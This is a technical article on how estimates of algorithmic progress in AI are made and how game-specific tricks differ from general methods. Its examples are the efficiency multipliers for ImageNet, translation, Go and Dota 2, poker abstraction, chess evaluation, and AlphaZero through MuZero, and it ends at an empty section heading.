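# Game-specific tricks and general-purpose methods in estimates of algorithmic progress

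## What does an estimate of algorithmic progress measure, and what makes a gain narrow?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the reduction over time in the computation or data a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance, when that reduction comes from better methods rather than better chips. Forecasters treat it as one of the main inputs to AI progress, along with the computation developers buy and the data they collect. Doubling the efficiency of a laboratory's methods has roughly the same effect as doubling its number of chips.

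Some of the oldest evidence of algorithmic progress comes from games. Chess and Go have fixed rules and clear results, so it is fairly easy to tell whether one program is stronger than another. But programmers have often made a program stronger by building in knowledge of one game, and most of that knowledge is useless in any other game. An estimate that draws on games may therefore mix savings that many AI developers could use with savings that only a chess programmer could use.

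### Holding performance constant

Computer scientists compare sorting algorithms by how the number of steps grows with the length of the list. Recognising images and playing Go have no equally clean measure of difficulty, and machine-learning researchers usually report higher scores without much attention to the computation required. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) instead fixed the score and compared the computation needed to reach it.

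They mainly compared later networks with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. For each later network, they counted the floating-point operations (additions and multiplications) used in training until it first matched that score. This count is the number of operations per image, times the number of images, times the number of passes through the collection. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image, and EfficientNet, from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. The number of images is the same for both, so AlexNet needed about 44 times as many operations as EfficientNet ((90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39)).

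That ratio is the efficiency multiplier. If $C_{old}(P)$ and $C_{new}(P)$ are the operations that an older and a newer method need to reach performance $P$, then

$$M = \frac{C_{old}(P)}{C_{new}(P)}$$

The doubling time is the time in which the multiplier grows by a factor of two. For a multiplier $M$ over a period $t$, assuming steady growth,

$$T = \frac{t}{\log_2 M}$$

A multiplier of 44 is about 5.5 doublings. Over seven years that gives a doubling time of 15 months; Hernandez and Brown report 16.

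Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms:

$$C_{eff} = C \times M$$

A developer who uses the same number of operations in 2019 as in 2012 has 44 times the effective compute, but only for reaching AlexNet's score. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, describes effective compute more generally as relative to the chosen level of performance.

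The choices behind an estimate affect it more than the formulas suggest. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy, almost its final score, after 62 of its 90 training passes. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the multiplier would have been 30x instead of 44x if AlexNet's developers had stopped there. The two researchers also smoothed the learning-rate schedule, which controls how far each training step moves the network. This alone often raised the measured efficiency of the later networks by a factor of two to four, but it made no meaningful difference to their final accuracy.

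One can also avoid picking a single threshold. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) criticises AlexNet's score as a low bar that tends to understate progress, and estimates the trend statistically across many models. Suppose that $\alpha_{compute}$ measures how much performance improves with the logarithm of computation, and $\alpha_{year}$ how much it improves with each later year of publication. The doubling time in years is then

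$$T = \ln 2 \times \frac{\alpha_{compute}}{\alpha_{year}}$$

The result for image recognition was about 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 to 25 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses the same broad approach and reports a median of 8.4 months, with an interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. So even in the fields with the best data, the upper end of the interval is more than three times the lower end.

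A method's multiplier may also vary with the amount of computation used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers evidence, partly by extrapolation, that two innovations could account for most of the measured progress in language models between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in sequence. The other was a better division of computation between the size of the model and the amount of training text. The gain from each depends on how much computation the developer uses, so some of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of new ideas may instead result from increased computation.

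Researchers can also measure how much better a model gets at a fixed budget. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes both kinds of comparison. For fixed performance, its example is GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. Because the two models come from different companies, the factor of five reflects a gap between developers at one moment as much as progress over time. Comparisons of game-playing systems have the same problem.

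### The 2020 measurements

Besides images, Hernandez and Brown looked at machine translation and two games, Go and Dota 2. Dota 2 is a video game between teams of five, and OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat its world champions, OG.

| Task | Older system | Newer system | Efficiency multiplier | Period | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, AlexNet's score | AlexNet | EfficientNet | 44x | 7 years | 16 months |
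| ImageNet, a higher score | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet | 10x | 4 years | 17 months |
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61x | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation, a higher score | GNMT | Transformer | 9x | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8x | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five, retrained | 5x | 2 months | 25 days |

(Their own table has six years in the first row, but the rest of the paper has seven, and the two networks date from June 2012 and May 2019.)

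Games have the fastest rates in the last column, but Hernandez and Brown warn against concluding that they are the fastest-moving part of AI. The Go and Dota figures cover short periods and are more the work of one research group than of a large scientific community, so Hernandez and Brown put the two rates in a different regime from those for images and translation. A single team that returns to its own recent project can remove waste it already knows about, but nobody should expect it to find another factor of five every two months.

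Part of the 5x gain on Dota reflects extra training that the original system needed because the game kept changing, though Hernandez and Brown say that this part is hard to measure. The makers of the game changed its balance about every two weeks during the ten months of the original training run, and OpenAI had to keep adapting a half-trained system to the new versions. The retrained system started from scratch on the final version. The interval is also uncertain, because the paper gives two months and OpenAI's web summary of the same work gives three, which would lengthen the doubling time from 25 days to about 39.

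All these figures leave out the computation spent on failed experiments and the progress that made a result possible in the first place. The constant-performance method needs an existing system, such as AlphaGo Zero, as a baseline. Hernandez and Brown guess that DQN, a 2013 network that learned Atari video games, could easily have needed 1,000 times more computation than AlphaGo to match it at Go if someone had simply made DQN bigger. No one has tested that number, and the constant-performance method cannot estimate it without such a system.

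### How a game-playing program works

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, describes the classic design of a game-playing program as two functions. A search function looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function scores each resulting position. Looking ahead this way is called tree search because the possible continuations branch like a tree. Alpha-beta search, the traditional form in chess, assumes best play by both sides and skips any branch that provably cannot change the choice of move. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, instead samples continuations, mostly of the moves that have turned out well so far.

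For decades programmers wrote the evaluation function by hand. In newer programs a neural network replaces it. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move, which the search uses to decide which moves to examine first, and an estimate of who will win, which replaces playing the game to the end.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) explains that the program starts with random moves and runs a tree search before each one. The search usually picks better moves than the program's neural network would alone, so the developers train the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger, and the cycle repeats. AlphaZero, the program's successor, applies a more generic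 version of this method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

To hold performance constant in a game one needs a scale of strength, and the usual one is Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the results between the players. If $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the ratings, the probability that player $a$ beats player $b$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}$$

A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four, and 400 points about ten in eleven. Elo has no natural link to computation, so a gain of 200 points may require twice the training compute at one level and ten times as much at another.

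Strength also depends on how long a program can search before each move. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with five seconds per move, while its network alone, playing the most probable move without search, had 3,055. Hernandez and Brown count only the operations used in training, so the comparison is fair only if both programs get the same time and similar hardware when they play.

### The Go figure, step by step

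Hernandez and Brown build the 8x from two numbers.

1. Over its whole training run, AlphaZero used 4.4 times fewer operations than AlphaGo Zero.
2. AlphaZero did not need its whole run to catch up. It matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of 700,000 training steps, and 700,000 / 390,000 is about 1.8.
3. The product, 4.4 × 1.8, is 7.9, which they round to 8x.
4. Eight is three doublings. The two systems are about a year apart, so the doubling time is 12 / 3 = 4 months.

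The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are imprecise. The 4.4 comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which gives estimates of the computation behind well-known AI systems that are intended to be correct only within a factor of two or three. If the ratio is off by a factor of two in either direction, the multiplier is between 4x (a doubling time of six months) and 16x (three months).

A more serious doubt is whether both numbers refer to the same AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind trained two versions. The first ran for three days, with a network of 20 blocks (groups of layers) and 4.9 million games of self-play. The second ran for 40 days, with 40 blocks and 29 million games, and DeepMind (2017) describes it as stronger. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the first AlphaZero paper, plots only the three-day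 version for comparison in Go. The team explains in a footnote that it did not try to reproduce the much longer training of the other version.

A rough count of self-play, which takes nearly all the computation, shows why this matters. AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go with 800 simulated continuations per move. The three-day AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games with 1,600. If games were equally long and the networks equally large, AlphaZero's full run took about twice as much computation as the three-day run, not 4.4 times less. The 40-day run, with its larger network, took about 5.5 times as much as AlphaZero, which is close to 4.4 given the margins of error. So the 4.4 seems to come from a comparison with the 40-day program, while the 390,000 steps seem to mark when AlphaZero reached the level of the three-day one. By the same count, AlphaZero at 390,000 steps had used about 1.2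 times as much computation as the three-day run, so there was no saving.

This is a reconstruction from published totals, and Hernandez and Brown may have had better information. But a large saving would be a little surprising, because AlphaZero gave up a trick that used the symmetry of the Go board to get eight times as much data from each game. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), the later journal version, describes this change. It also reports 13 days of training for Go where the 2017 paper reports 34 hours, with the same number of chips generating games, so it matters which run the 390,000 steps come from. The 8x estimate is best read as historical, without much confidence that performance was constant.

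### Two tests for a narrow gain

Even with a correct multiplier for Go, we wouldn't know whether the saving in computation is specific to Go or applies to AI more widely. Two tests help answer this. The first is whether the innovation uses knowledge of one game, and the second is whether it saves computation on other tasks without being rebuilt.

Many cases are easy to classify. Strong chess programs use a table of perfect play for every ending with six or fewer pieces. The table contains only facts about chess and saves no computation in Go or translation, so it is narrow on both counts and is a game-specific trick in the full sense. Reading a program's design is often enough to settle the first test, but the second takes an experiment on another task.

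The two tests can give different results, as they do for Monte Carlo tree search in its original form. It passes the first test as a general method because it needs only the rules and can judge a position by sampling continuations. In Go it worked much better than the older alpha-beta search, as Plaat recounts. For years this advantage did not carry over to chess, where programs with traditional Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker than alpha-beta programs, according to Silver and colleagues in the 2017 AlphaZero paper.

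The result of the second test can also change over time. AlphaZero combined the same family of search with a trained network and beat Stockfish, one of the best alpha-beta chess programs. Whether a gain transfers may depend on what else is in the system, so a method that looks narrow can turn out to be general a decade later. The Dota comparison cannot show whether a gain transfers, because both of its measurements come from Dota.

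## Which innovations stayed inside one game?

Few innovations are as narrow as a table of chess endings. Most combine a general idea with details specific to one game. Programmers have used such details to shrink the problem, to supply knowledge the program would otherwise have to compute, or to change the goal it trains on. Poker programs mostly shrink the problem, while classical chess programs mostly rely on supplied knowledge. OpenAI Five used game details in all three ways.

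### Poker: solving a smaller game

In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards, and the dealer reveals up to five public cards over four rounds of betting. Opponents soon stop calling a player who bets only with good hands, so the right action with one hand depends on what the player would do with all the others. Poker programs therefore traditionally compute a strategy for the whole game in advance. They aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one player wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average if the players take turns acting first.

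Two-player no-limit poker is too large for a standard solver. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) counts the states in a version where players may bet any whole number of dollars. If each player starts with 20,000 dollars and the blinds (forced opening bets) are 50 and 100, the game has $6.31 \times 10^{164}$ states and $6.38 \times 10^{161}$ decision points, meaning distinct combinations of a player's own cards, the public cards and the betting so far. A standard solver stores two numbers for every action at every decision point, which would take about $10^{138}$ yottabytes of memory (a yottabyte is $10^{24}$ bytes).

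Most of that size comes from the betting. The 2009 Annual Computer Poker Competition used stacks of 400 dollars and blinds of 1 and 2, which gives a game with about $1.4 \times 10^{51}$ states. Multiplying every amount by 50 made the game roughly $10^{113}$ times larger, although a human would probably play the two versions in much the same way.

Developers of poker programs build a smaller version of the game, solve it, and translate the solution back to the full game. *Signal Observation Models and Historical Information Integration in Poker Hand Abstraction* (2024) calls this the abstraction-solving-translation paradigm.

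Some poker hands can be grouped without losing any strategic information. Before any public cards appear in Texas hold'em, a player can hold 1,326 different two-card hands, made up of 78 pairs, 312 suited hands and 936 unsuited hands. No suit is better than another, so merging hands that differ only in suit leaves 13 + 78 + 78 = 169. *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (2018) recounts that lossless grouping was enough to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a small artificial variant with $3.1 \times 10^9$ nodes. In full Texas hold'em, it reduces the final round only about 23-fold.

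Further savings require treating hands that really differ as the same. Suppose a program has sorted final-round hands into weak (0), medium (1) and strong (2), and must now put four hands from an earlier round into two groups. The table gives the probability that each hand ends up in each class.

| Hand | Weak | Medium | Strong | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
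| R | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| S | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Grouping by average strength would put P with Q, even though players should bet them differently. P is a steady, middling hand, while Q resembles four cards of one suit, which become strong if a fifth arrives and are nearly worthless otherwise. Potential-aware abstraction compares whole rows using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest total of probability moved times classes moved that turns one row into the other. Turning P into Q means moving 0.5 down one class and 0.5 up one class, a distance of 1.0. The distance from P to R is 0.1, and from Q to S it is 0.2 (0.1 moved two classes). The sensible groups are therefore {P, R} and {Q, S}.

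Real programs do this for millions of hands. Libratus, a Carnegie Mellon program that beat four top professionals at the two-player game in 2017, grouped its hands with an algorithm of this family. The table combines Johanson's counts with the group counts in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) for the blueprint, the strategy that Libratus computed in advance.

| Betting round | Deals seen by one player | After merging equivalent suits | Groups in Libratus's blueprint |
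| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1,326 | 169 | no lossy grouping |
| Second | 25,989,600 | 1,286,792 | no lossy grouping |
| Third | 1,221,511,200 | 55,190,538 | 2.5 million |
| Fourth | 56,189,515,200 | 2,428,287,420 | 1.25 million |

On the fourth round, each group contains on average about 1,900 hands that differ by more than suit.

Poker programs also shrink the game by allowing only a few bet sizes. Claudico, a 2015 program, used sizes its developers chose by hand, from a tenth of the pot to all of a player's chips. Even then, the solver ran for several months on 961 processor cores, according to *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015). Libratus took most of its sizes from those that earlier leading programs used most often. Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker, considers between 1 and 14 sizes at each decision (Brown and Sandholm,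 *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, 2019).

**Solving the small game.** Libratus and Pluribus both use versions of counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself, starting with random play, and keeps a running total (the regret) of how much better each action would have done than its actual mix of actions. It then plays each action in proportion to its positive regret. Suppose the group {Q, S} has regrets of 30 for raising, 10 for calling and −5 for folding. The program raises 75% of the time and calls 25%. In the next simulated hand, raising is worth −4, calling 8 and folding −1. The mix was worth 0.75 × (−4) + 0.25 × 8 = −1, so the regret for raising falls by 3 to 27, the regret for calling rises by 9 to 19, and the regret for folding stays at −5. The program now raises about 59% of the time (27/46). In a two-player game, the average strategy over many rounds approaches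 an equilibrium.

Storing one set of regrets for Q and S together halves the memory needed in this example and reduces the number of simulations needed before the numbers settle. But if Q should raise more often than S, their updates pull the shared strategy in opposite directions.

**Translating back.** With hand S, the program looks up the mix for {Q, S} and uses it. Translating an opponent's bet is harder because the opponent may choose a size that the small game lacks. Pluribus handles slightly unusual first-round bets with the pseudoharmonic mapping. If the nearest permitted bets are $s$ and $l$ (smaller and larger, as fractions of the pot) and the opponent bets $x$, the program treats the bet as $s$ with probability

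$$p_s = \frac{(l - x)(1 + s)}{(l - s)(1 + x)}$$

For a bet of three-quarters of the pot, when the allowed sizes are half pot and full pot, this gives (0.25 × 1.5) / (0.5 × 1.75), or 43%.

An equilibrium of the small game comes with no guarantee in the real one, as *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) notes for three-player poker. Brown and Sandholm's test games show how much this matters. With only its blueprint, Libratus lost to Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program, by 8 ± 15 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, a statistical tie. The complete program, which recomputes a finer strategy during play, won by 63 ± 28.

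Libratus needed around 15 million core hours and Pluribus 12,400, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The ratio of about 1,200 doesn't measure a gain in efficiency, because the programs play different games against different opponents. Brown and Sandholm also limited the size of Pluribus's abstraction so that the strategy would fit into 128 gigabytes of memory during play, and a coarser abstraction takes less computation to solve.

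In the Libratus paper, Brown and Sandholm write that their techniques "are not specific to poker". Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques*, are less optimistic about abstraction, which groups similar situations together. They write that much of the earlier work relies on poker measures such as expected hand strength, which nobody can extend to another game without extensive analysis of that game. The two papers can be reconciled because the solver needs only the rules of a game, while abstraction needs a measure of which situations are alike. That measure is easy to compute in poker because the cards do not depend on the betting, so a program can compare deals without going through the betting. In a game without this separation, a program may have to visit every possible ending to compare two situations, which is the work abstraction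 is meant to avoid.

Kim and Sandholm also try to build a general replacement. They treat each action as a word and records of play as text, train a vector for each action as language researchers do for words, and group actions whose vectors are close. In a simplified poker game with 256 cards, the nearest neighbours of card 127 were cards 119 to 126, although the algorithm had no information about the order of the cards. The method produces usable abstractions but does not beat the specialised ones. For the 256-card demonstration, they first solved the game and then generated a billion hands from the solution. This would not work for a game too large to solve, but the method can use other records of play.

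Grouping similar situations is a general method, much older than computer poker. Rounding a measurement is one example. The groups can also be useful without the small game built from them. *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2018) uses them as input features for neural networks, though still for poker.

### Chess: knowledge written in advance

Chess hides nothing from the players, so a program can search forward from the position on the board, and the quality of its play depends heavily on its evaluation function. In Stockfish that function was a handwritten formula until 2020, when the developers added a neural network. Silver and colleagues list its ingredients in the 2017 AlphaZero paper. They include the value of each piece, its value on each square, the number of moves it can make, the arrangement of pawns and the safety of the king. The program multiplies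 each feature $f_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds the results:

$$v = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

Suppose White is a pawn ahead (+1.00) and has five more available moves than Black (5 × 0.04 = +0.20), but also has two pawns stuck on the same file (−0.15) and an exposed king (−0.40). With these illustrative weights, the total is +0.65, a modest advantage for White.

Each term replaces some search. An exposed king is bad because the opponent may have a winning attack, and a program without a king-safety term would have to find that attack move by move. Chess has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering examines about $35^{d/2}$ positions to look $d$ half-moves ahead, so looking one full move further (a move by each side) takes about 35 times as much computation. A term that warns of danger one move earlier can in principle avoid that increase with a few additions.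 Real programs also skip moves that merely look bad, so extra depth takes much less computation than this and the real saving is smaller.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, built this idea into its hardware. It had 480 custom chess chips, and its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, wrote that the chips recognised about 8,000 different patterns. Those circuits were of no use for any other game. Stockfish ran on ordinary processors, and its developers tested changes to its evaluation formula over many thousands of fast games on volunteers' computers. Hernandez and Brown's method would miss nearly all of this work, because it was done by programmers and through test games, with no network to train.

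An opening book is a stored list of positions with recommended moves. At the start of the game, the program plays from the book instead of searching. Grandmasters prepared about 4,000 positions by hand for Deep Blue's book.

Endgame tables do the same for the end, and they are exact. Programmers compute them backwards, a technique called retrograde analysis:

1. List every position with a given set of pieces, for each side to move.
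2. Mark the positions in which the side to move is checkmated as lost.
3. Mark a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat step 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

A search that reaches a position in the table can stop there with a perfect answer. Storage limits how many pieces the tables can cover, because each combination of $n$ pieces allows up to $2 \times 64^n$ arrangements. That is about 137 billion for six pieces, before the programmer removes illegal and mirror-image positions, and a seventh piece multiplies the number by up to 64.

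None of this transfers unchanged, even to similar games. In shogi a player can return captured pieces to the board as their own, so the board doesn't empty out as a chess board does, and a program would almost never use a six-piece endgame table. In Go all stones have the same value, so the largest term of a chess evaluation disappears, and Go programmers wrote their own input features instead. The methods behind the knowledge transfer much more easily. Checkers programs use retrograde analysis to build their own tables, and a weighted sum of features is one of the most common models in statistics.

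### Dota 2: fixed choices and a changed goal

OpenAI Five learned mainly through self-play with a standard learning algorithm, and neither depends on Dota. OpenAI's team also designed a good deal of the system by hand, and Berner, Brockman and colleagues list those parts in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

| Part | What the team fixed | How it saves work |
| --- | --- | --- |
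| Heroes (player characters) | 17 of the game's 117 | smaller problem |
| Items | None that let a player control several units at once | smaller problem |
| Abilities | A fixed order of upgrades for each hero | supplied knowledge |
| Purchases | A fixed order, plus a rule for restocking consumables | supplied knowledge |
| Inventory | A rule that keeps roughly the most valuable items in use | supplied knowledge |
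| Courier (a unit that carries items) | A hand-written controller | supplied knowledge |
| Inputs | About 16,000 values describing the game, instead of the screen image | supplied knowledge |
| Rewards | Points for gold, kills, buildings and other events | changed goal |

Seventeen heroes allow 4,900,896 pairings of two five-hero teams, while 117 would allow about $2.2 \times 10^{16}$. The smaller pool does not reduce training compute in that proportion, because some of what a network learns about one line-up helps with others. But with so few pairings, OpenAI could precompute the chance of winning for each one and choose heroes by looking ahead through the draft. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at this reduced version of Dota 2, so any estimate that holds its performance constant applies only to that version.

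The scripts were partly left over from earlier stages of the project. The network controlled only a few actions at first, and the team handed over more as the project went on. One of these was buyback, in which a player pays to bring a dead hero back at once. The network at first used buyback worse than the script had, and its overall strategy began to adapt to games full of bad buybacks. The team had to phase the change in slowly so that the network would not have to relearn skills at great expense. The team left the remaining scripts in place because the program was already superhuman, although Berner and colleagues believe that it would eventually have played better without them.

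Reading values directly from the game also saved computation, because drawing the screen for every training game would have multiplied the amount the project used many times over. Valve, which makes Dota 2, added a faster way to collect the data, and few developers training on other games can count on such help.

The rewards change the learning problem the most. A game lasts about 20,000 steps, so a program trained only on whether it won gets little information about which steps mattered. OpenAI therefore gave each hero 5 points for a win, −1 for its own death, 0.006 for each unit of gold and 6 when its team destroyed a barracks, one of the main defensive buildings. Killing an enemy hero carried −0.6 because a kill also brings so much gold and experience that OpenAI wanted to reduce the total reward. Members of the OpenAI team set these numbers at the start, based on their familiarity with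 the game, and changed them little afterwards.

Two further adjustments apply to any team game in principle, though the settings are for Dota. The team multiplied every reward except the win by $0.6^{T/10}$, where $T$ is minutes played, because heroes earn far more late in the game. After 30 minutes a barracks is worth 1.3 points instead of 6, and the win is still worth 5. A "team spirit" setting $\tau$ divides rewards among the five heroes:

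$$r_i = (1 - \tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar{\rho}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is what hero $i$ earned and $\bar{\rho}$ is the team's average. If one hero earns 10 points, the others earn nothing and $\tau$ is 0.3, that hero receives 7.6 and the others 0.6 each. Low values of $\tau$ make it clearer early in training which hero's action earned the reward, and the developers raised $\tau$ as training went on.

A program that trains on such points may learn to collect them at the expense of winning. Potential-based shaping is a general theory for avoiding this. It uses a function $\Phi$ that scores each state of the game, and gives an extra reward of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. These extra rewards cancel over a whole game, so the best strategy stays the same. OpenAI modelled its rewards only loosely on this theory, and Berner and colleagues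 say that the guarantee does not apply. For example, a hero keeps its reward for gold even after losing the gold, so the extra rewards cannot all cancel.

OpenAI ran a small experiment without shaping, giving rewards only for winning and losing. The program still reached 155 on TrueSkill, a rating scale similar to Elo on which a scripted opponent rates about 100 and the version that beat the champions rates 254. It needed far more games than the shaped version to get there, so shaping was unnecessary for learning to play decently but greatly reduced the training required. The experiment covers only early training, and nobody knows how much training the program would have needed to reach champion level without shaping.

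The 5x saving from retraining OpenAI Five doesn't measure the contribution of any of these parts, because the retrained system also used the final rewards, scripts and hero pool. Berner and colleagues hypothesise that their methods could solve any purely competitive two-team game that developers can simulate on a large enough scale. That may be true of the learning algorithm, but each new game would need its own rewards, and probably its own scripts. OpenAI scripted the order of purchases, whereas for a similar decision in the strategy game StarCraft II, DeepMind's AlphaStar, from the same period, used statistics from human games to guide the order of construction.

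## Which innovations spread beyond the game they came from?

The two parts of OpenAI Five that did not depend on Dota 2 both came from earlier work. Self-play dates from a 1950s checkers program. The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), was a general method that OpenAI researchers had published in 2017 after testing it on simulated robots and Atari games. Among other methods used in game-playing programs, some began in one game and later worked in others, and some began in image recognition or translation.

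### Self-play and Monte Carlo tree search

Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021), in *Student of Games*, trace self-play to Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program improved its evaluation function by playing against itself. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM used self-play to train TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that reached master level. A small neural network estimated the chance of winning from each position $s$. After each move, the program shifted that estimate towards the estimate for the next position, $s'$:

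$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[V(s') - V(s)]$$

If the network gave a 60% chance of winning before the move and 50% after it, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1, the first estimate falls to 59%. At the end of the game the real result replaces $V(s')$, and over many games these results change the estimates for earlier positions too. The rule, temporal-difference learning, came from outside backgammon, as Richard Sutton had published it in 1988 as a general method of prediction.

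For about two decades, self-play helped chess and Go programs much less than it helped backgammon programs. Backgammon's dice force a program into varied positions, while a program that plays itself at a game without chance may repeat a narrow set of games. Plaat writes that stable self-play is difficult, and that it took until AlphaGo in 2016 to produce world-champion play in a game as complex as Go. AlphaGo combined self-play with deep neural networks and Monte Carlo tree search.

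Monte Carlo tree search itself began in computer Go. The program runs many simulations before each move, and each simulation has four steps:

1. Start at the current position and follow moves through the tree built so far.
2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Estimate who will win from there. The original programs played the game out with quick, partly random moves.
4. Go back along the path and update the average result and the number of visits for every move on it.

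The choice of move in step 1 has to balance moves that look good against moves that the search has barely examined. AlphaZero and its relatives pick the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the move's average result, $P(a)$ the probability the neural network gives it, $N(a)$ its number of visits, $N$ the total visits to all moves, and $c$ a number that starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly. Suppose that after 100 simulations move X has 80 visits, an average of 0.60 and a network probability of 0.6, while move Y has 20 visits, an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.4. X scores 0.69 and Y scores 0.74, so the next simulation tries Y despite its lower average.

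The best Go programs of this type, Crazy Stone and Zen, reached strong amateur level (6 dan), though Schmid and colleagues note that they still needed hand-written Go knowledge. The search itself needs only the rules, or a simulator that applies them, so it also works on planning problems with a single decision-maker. In those problems, it converges on the best plan as the number of simulations grows. This guarantee doesn't extend to games with hidden information, because a player's best move there depends on what the opponent can infer.

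### From AlphaGo Zero to MuZero

AlphaGo Zero combined self-play and tree search with a single network, but some of its design choices suited Go in particular. Silver and colleagues changed several of them to make AlphaZero, which no longer exploits the symmetry of the board. It predicts the expected result instead of the probability of winning, to allow for draws. It also updates one network continually, whereas AlphaGo Zero let a new network generate training games only after it had won 55% of its games against the best earlier one. The team stopped tuning the search separately for each game, except that they scaled the random noise that makes the program try unusual moves to the number of legal moves.

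Silver and colleagues then trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game and played 100-game matches at one minute per move. AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It beat Elmo, the leading shogi program, with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and won 60 to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Its rating passed Stockfish's after four hours of training and Elmo's after less than two. Google used 5,000 of its custom chips to generate the training games, so those four hours used 20,000 chip-hours.

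*Learning Chess With Language Models and Transformers* (2022) mentions a debate about whether Stockfish would have done better against AlphaZero on stronger hardware. In a later match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. Outsiders also rebuilt AlphaZero's method, which is better evidence that it is general than a match run by its inventors. Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, describe how volunteers did this without DeepMind's code or trained networks. The volunteers adapted Leela Zero, an open-source imitation of AlphaGo Zero, to chess and generated the training games on their own computers. Training took months instead of hours. The resulting program, Leela Chess Zero, beat its first human grandmaster in April 2018 and won a cup for leading chess programs in February 2019.

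AlphaZero's method transferred to other games, but each new game needs the full training run, and the copy that plays chess cannot play shogi. A multiplier measured within Go, such as the doubtful 8x, does not include the decades of work on chess evaluation that the method made unnecessary.

AlphaZero's search still relies on the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of the game. MuZero, its successor, replaces the rules inside the search with three learned functions, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe:

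1. A representation function turns what the program sees, such as a board or the last 32 frames of a video game, into a list of numbers (the hidden state).
2. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
3. A prediction function takes a hidden state, and outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the total future reward.

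The search runs entirely on hidden states. The developers train the three functions together to predict, for five steps ahead, the rewards the program received, the actions the search preferred and the eventual results. A hidden state does not have to resemble a real position, so the network does not have to model details that don't affect the decision.

In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength with a smaller network (16 blocks instead of 20). More importantly, the same algorithm also worked on 57 Atari games, where methods that plan ahead had long done badly. MuZero's median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, against 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier program, and it used 20 billion frames of play, a little over half of R2D2's 37.5 billion. The frame counts are a poor guide to computation, because MuZero runs 50 simulations before each choice of action and R2D2 runs none.

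MuZero has also had some use outside games. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites a version for environments with chance events and another that controls the bit rate in video compression. The second version keeps MuZero's search and uses a form of self-competition, which is related to self-play. Schrittwieser and colleagues say the original MuZero did not handle games with hidden information, such as poker.

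### Networks from image recognition and translation

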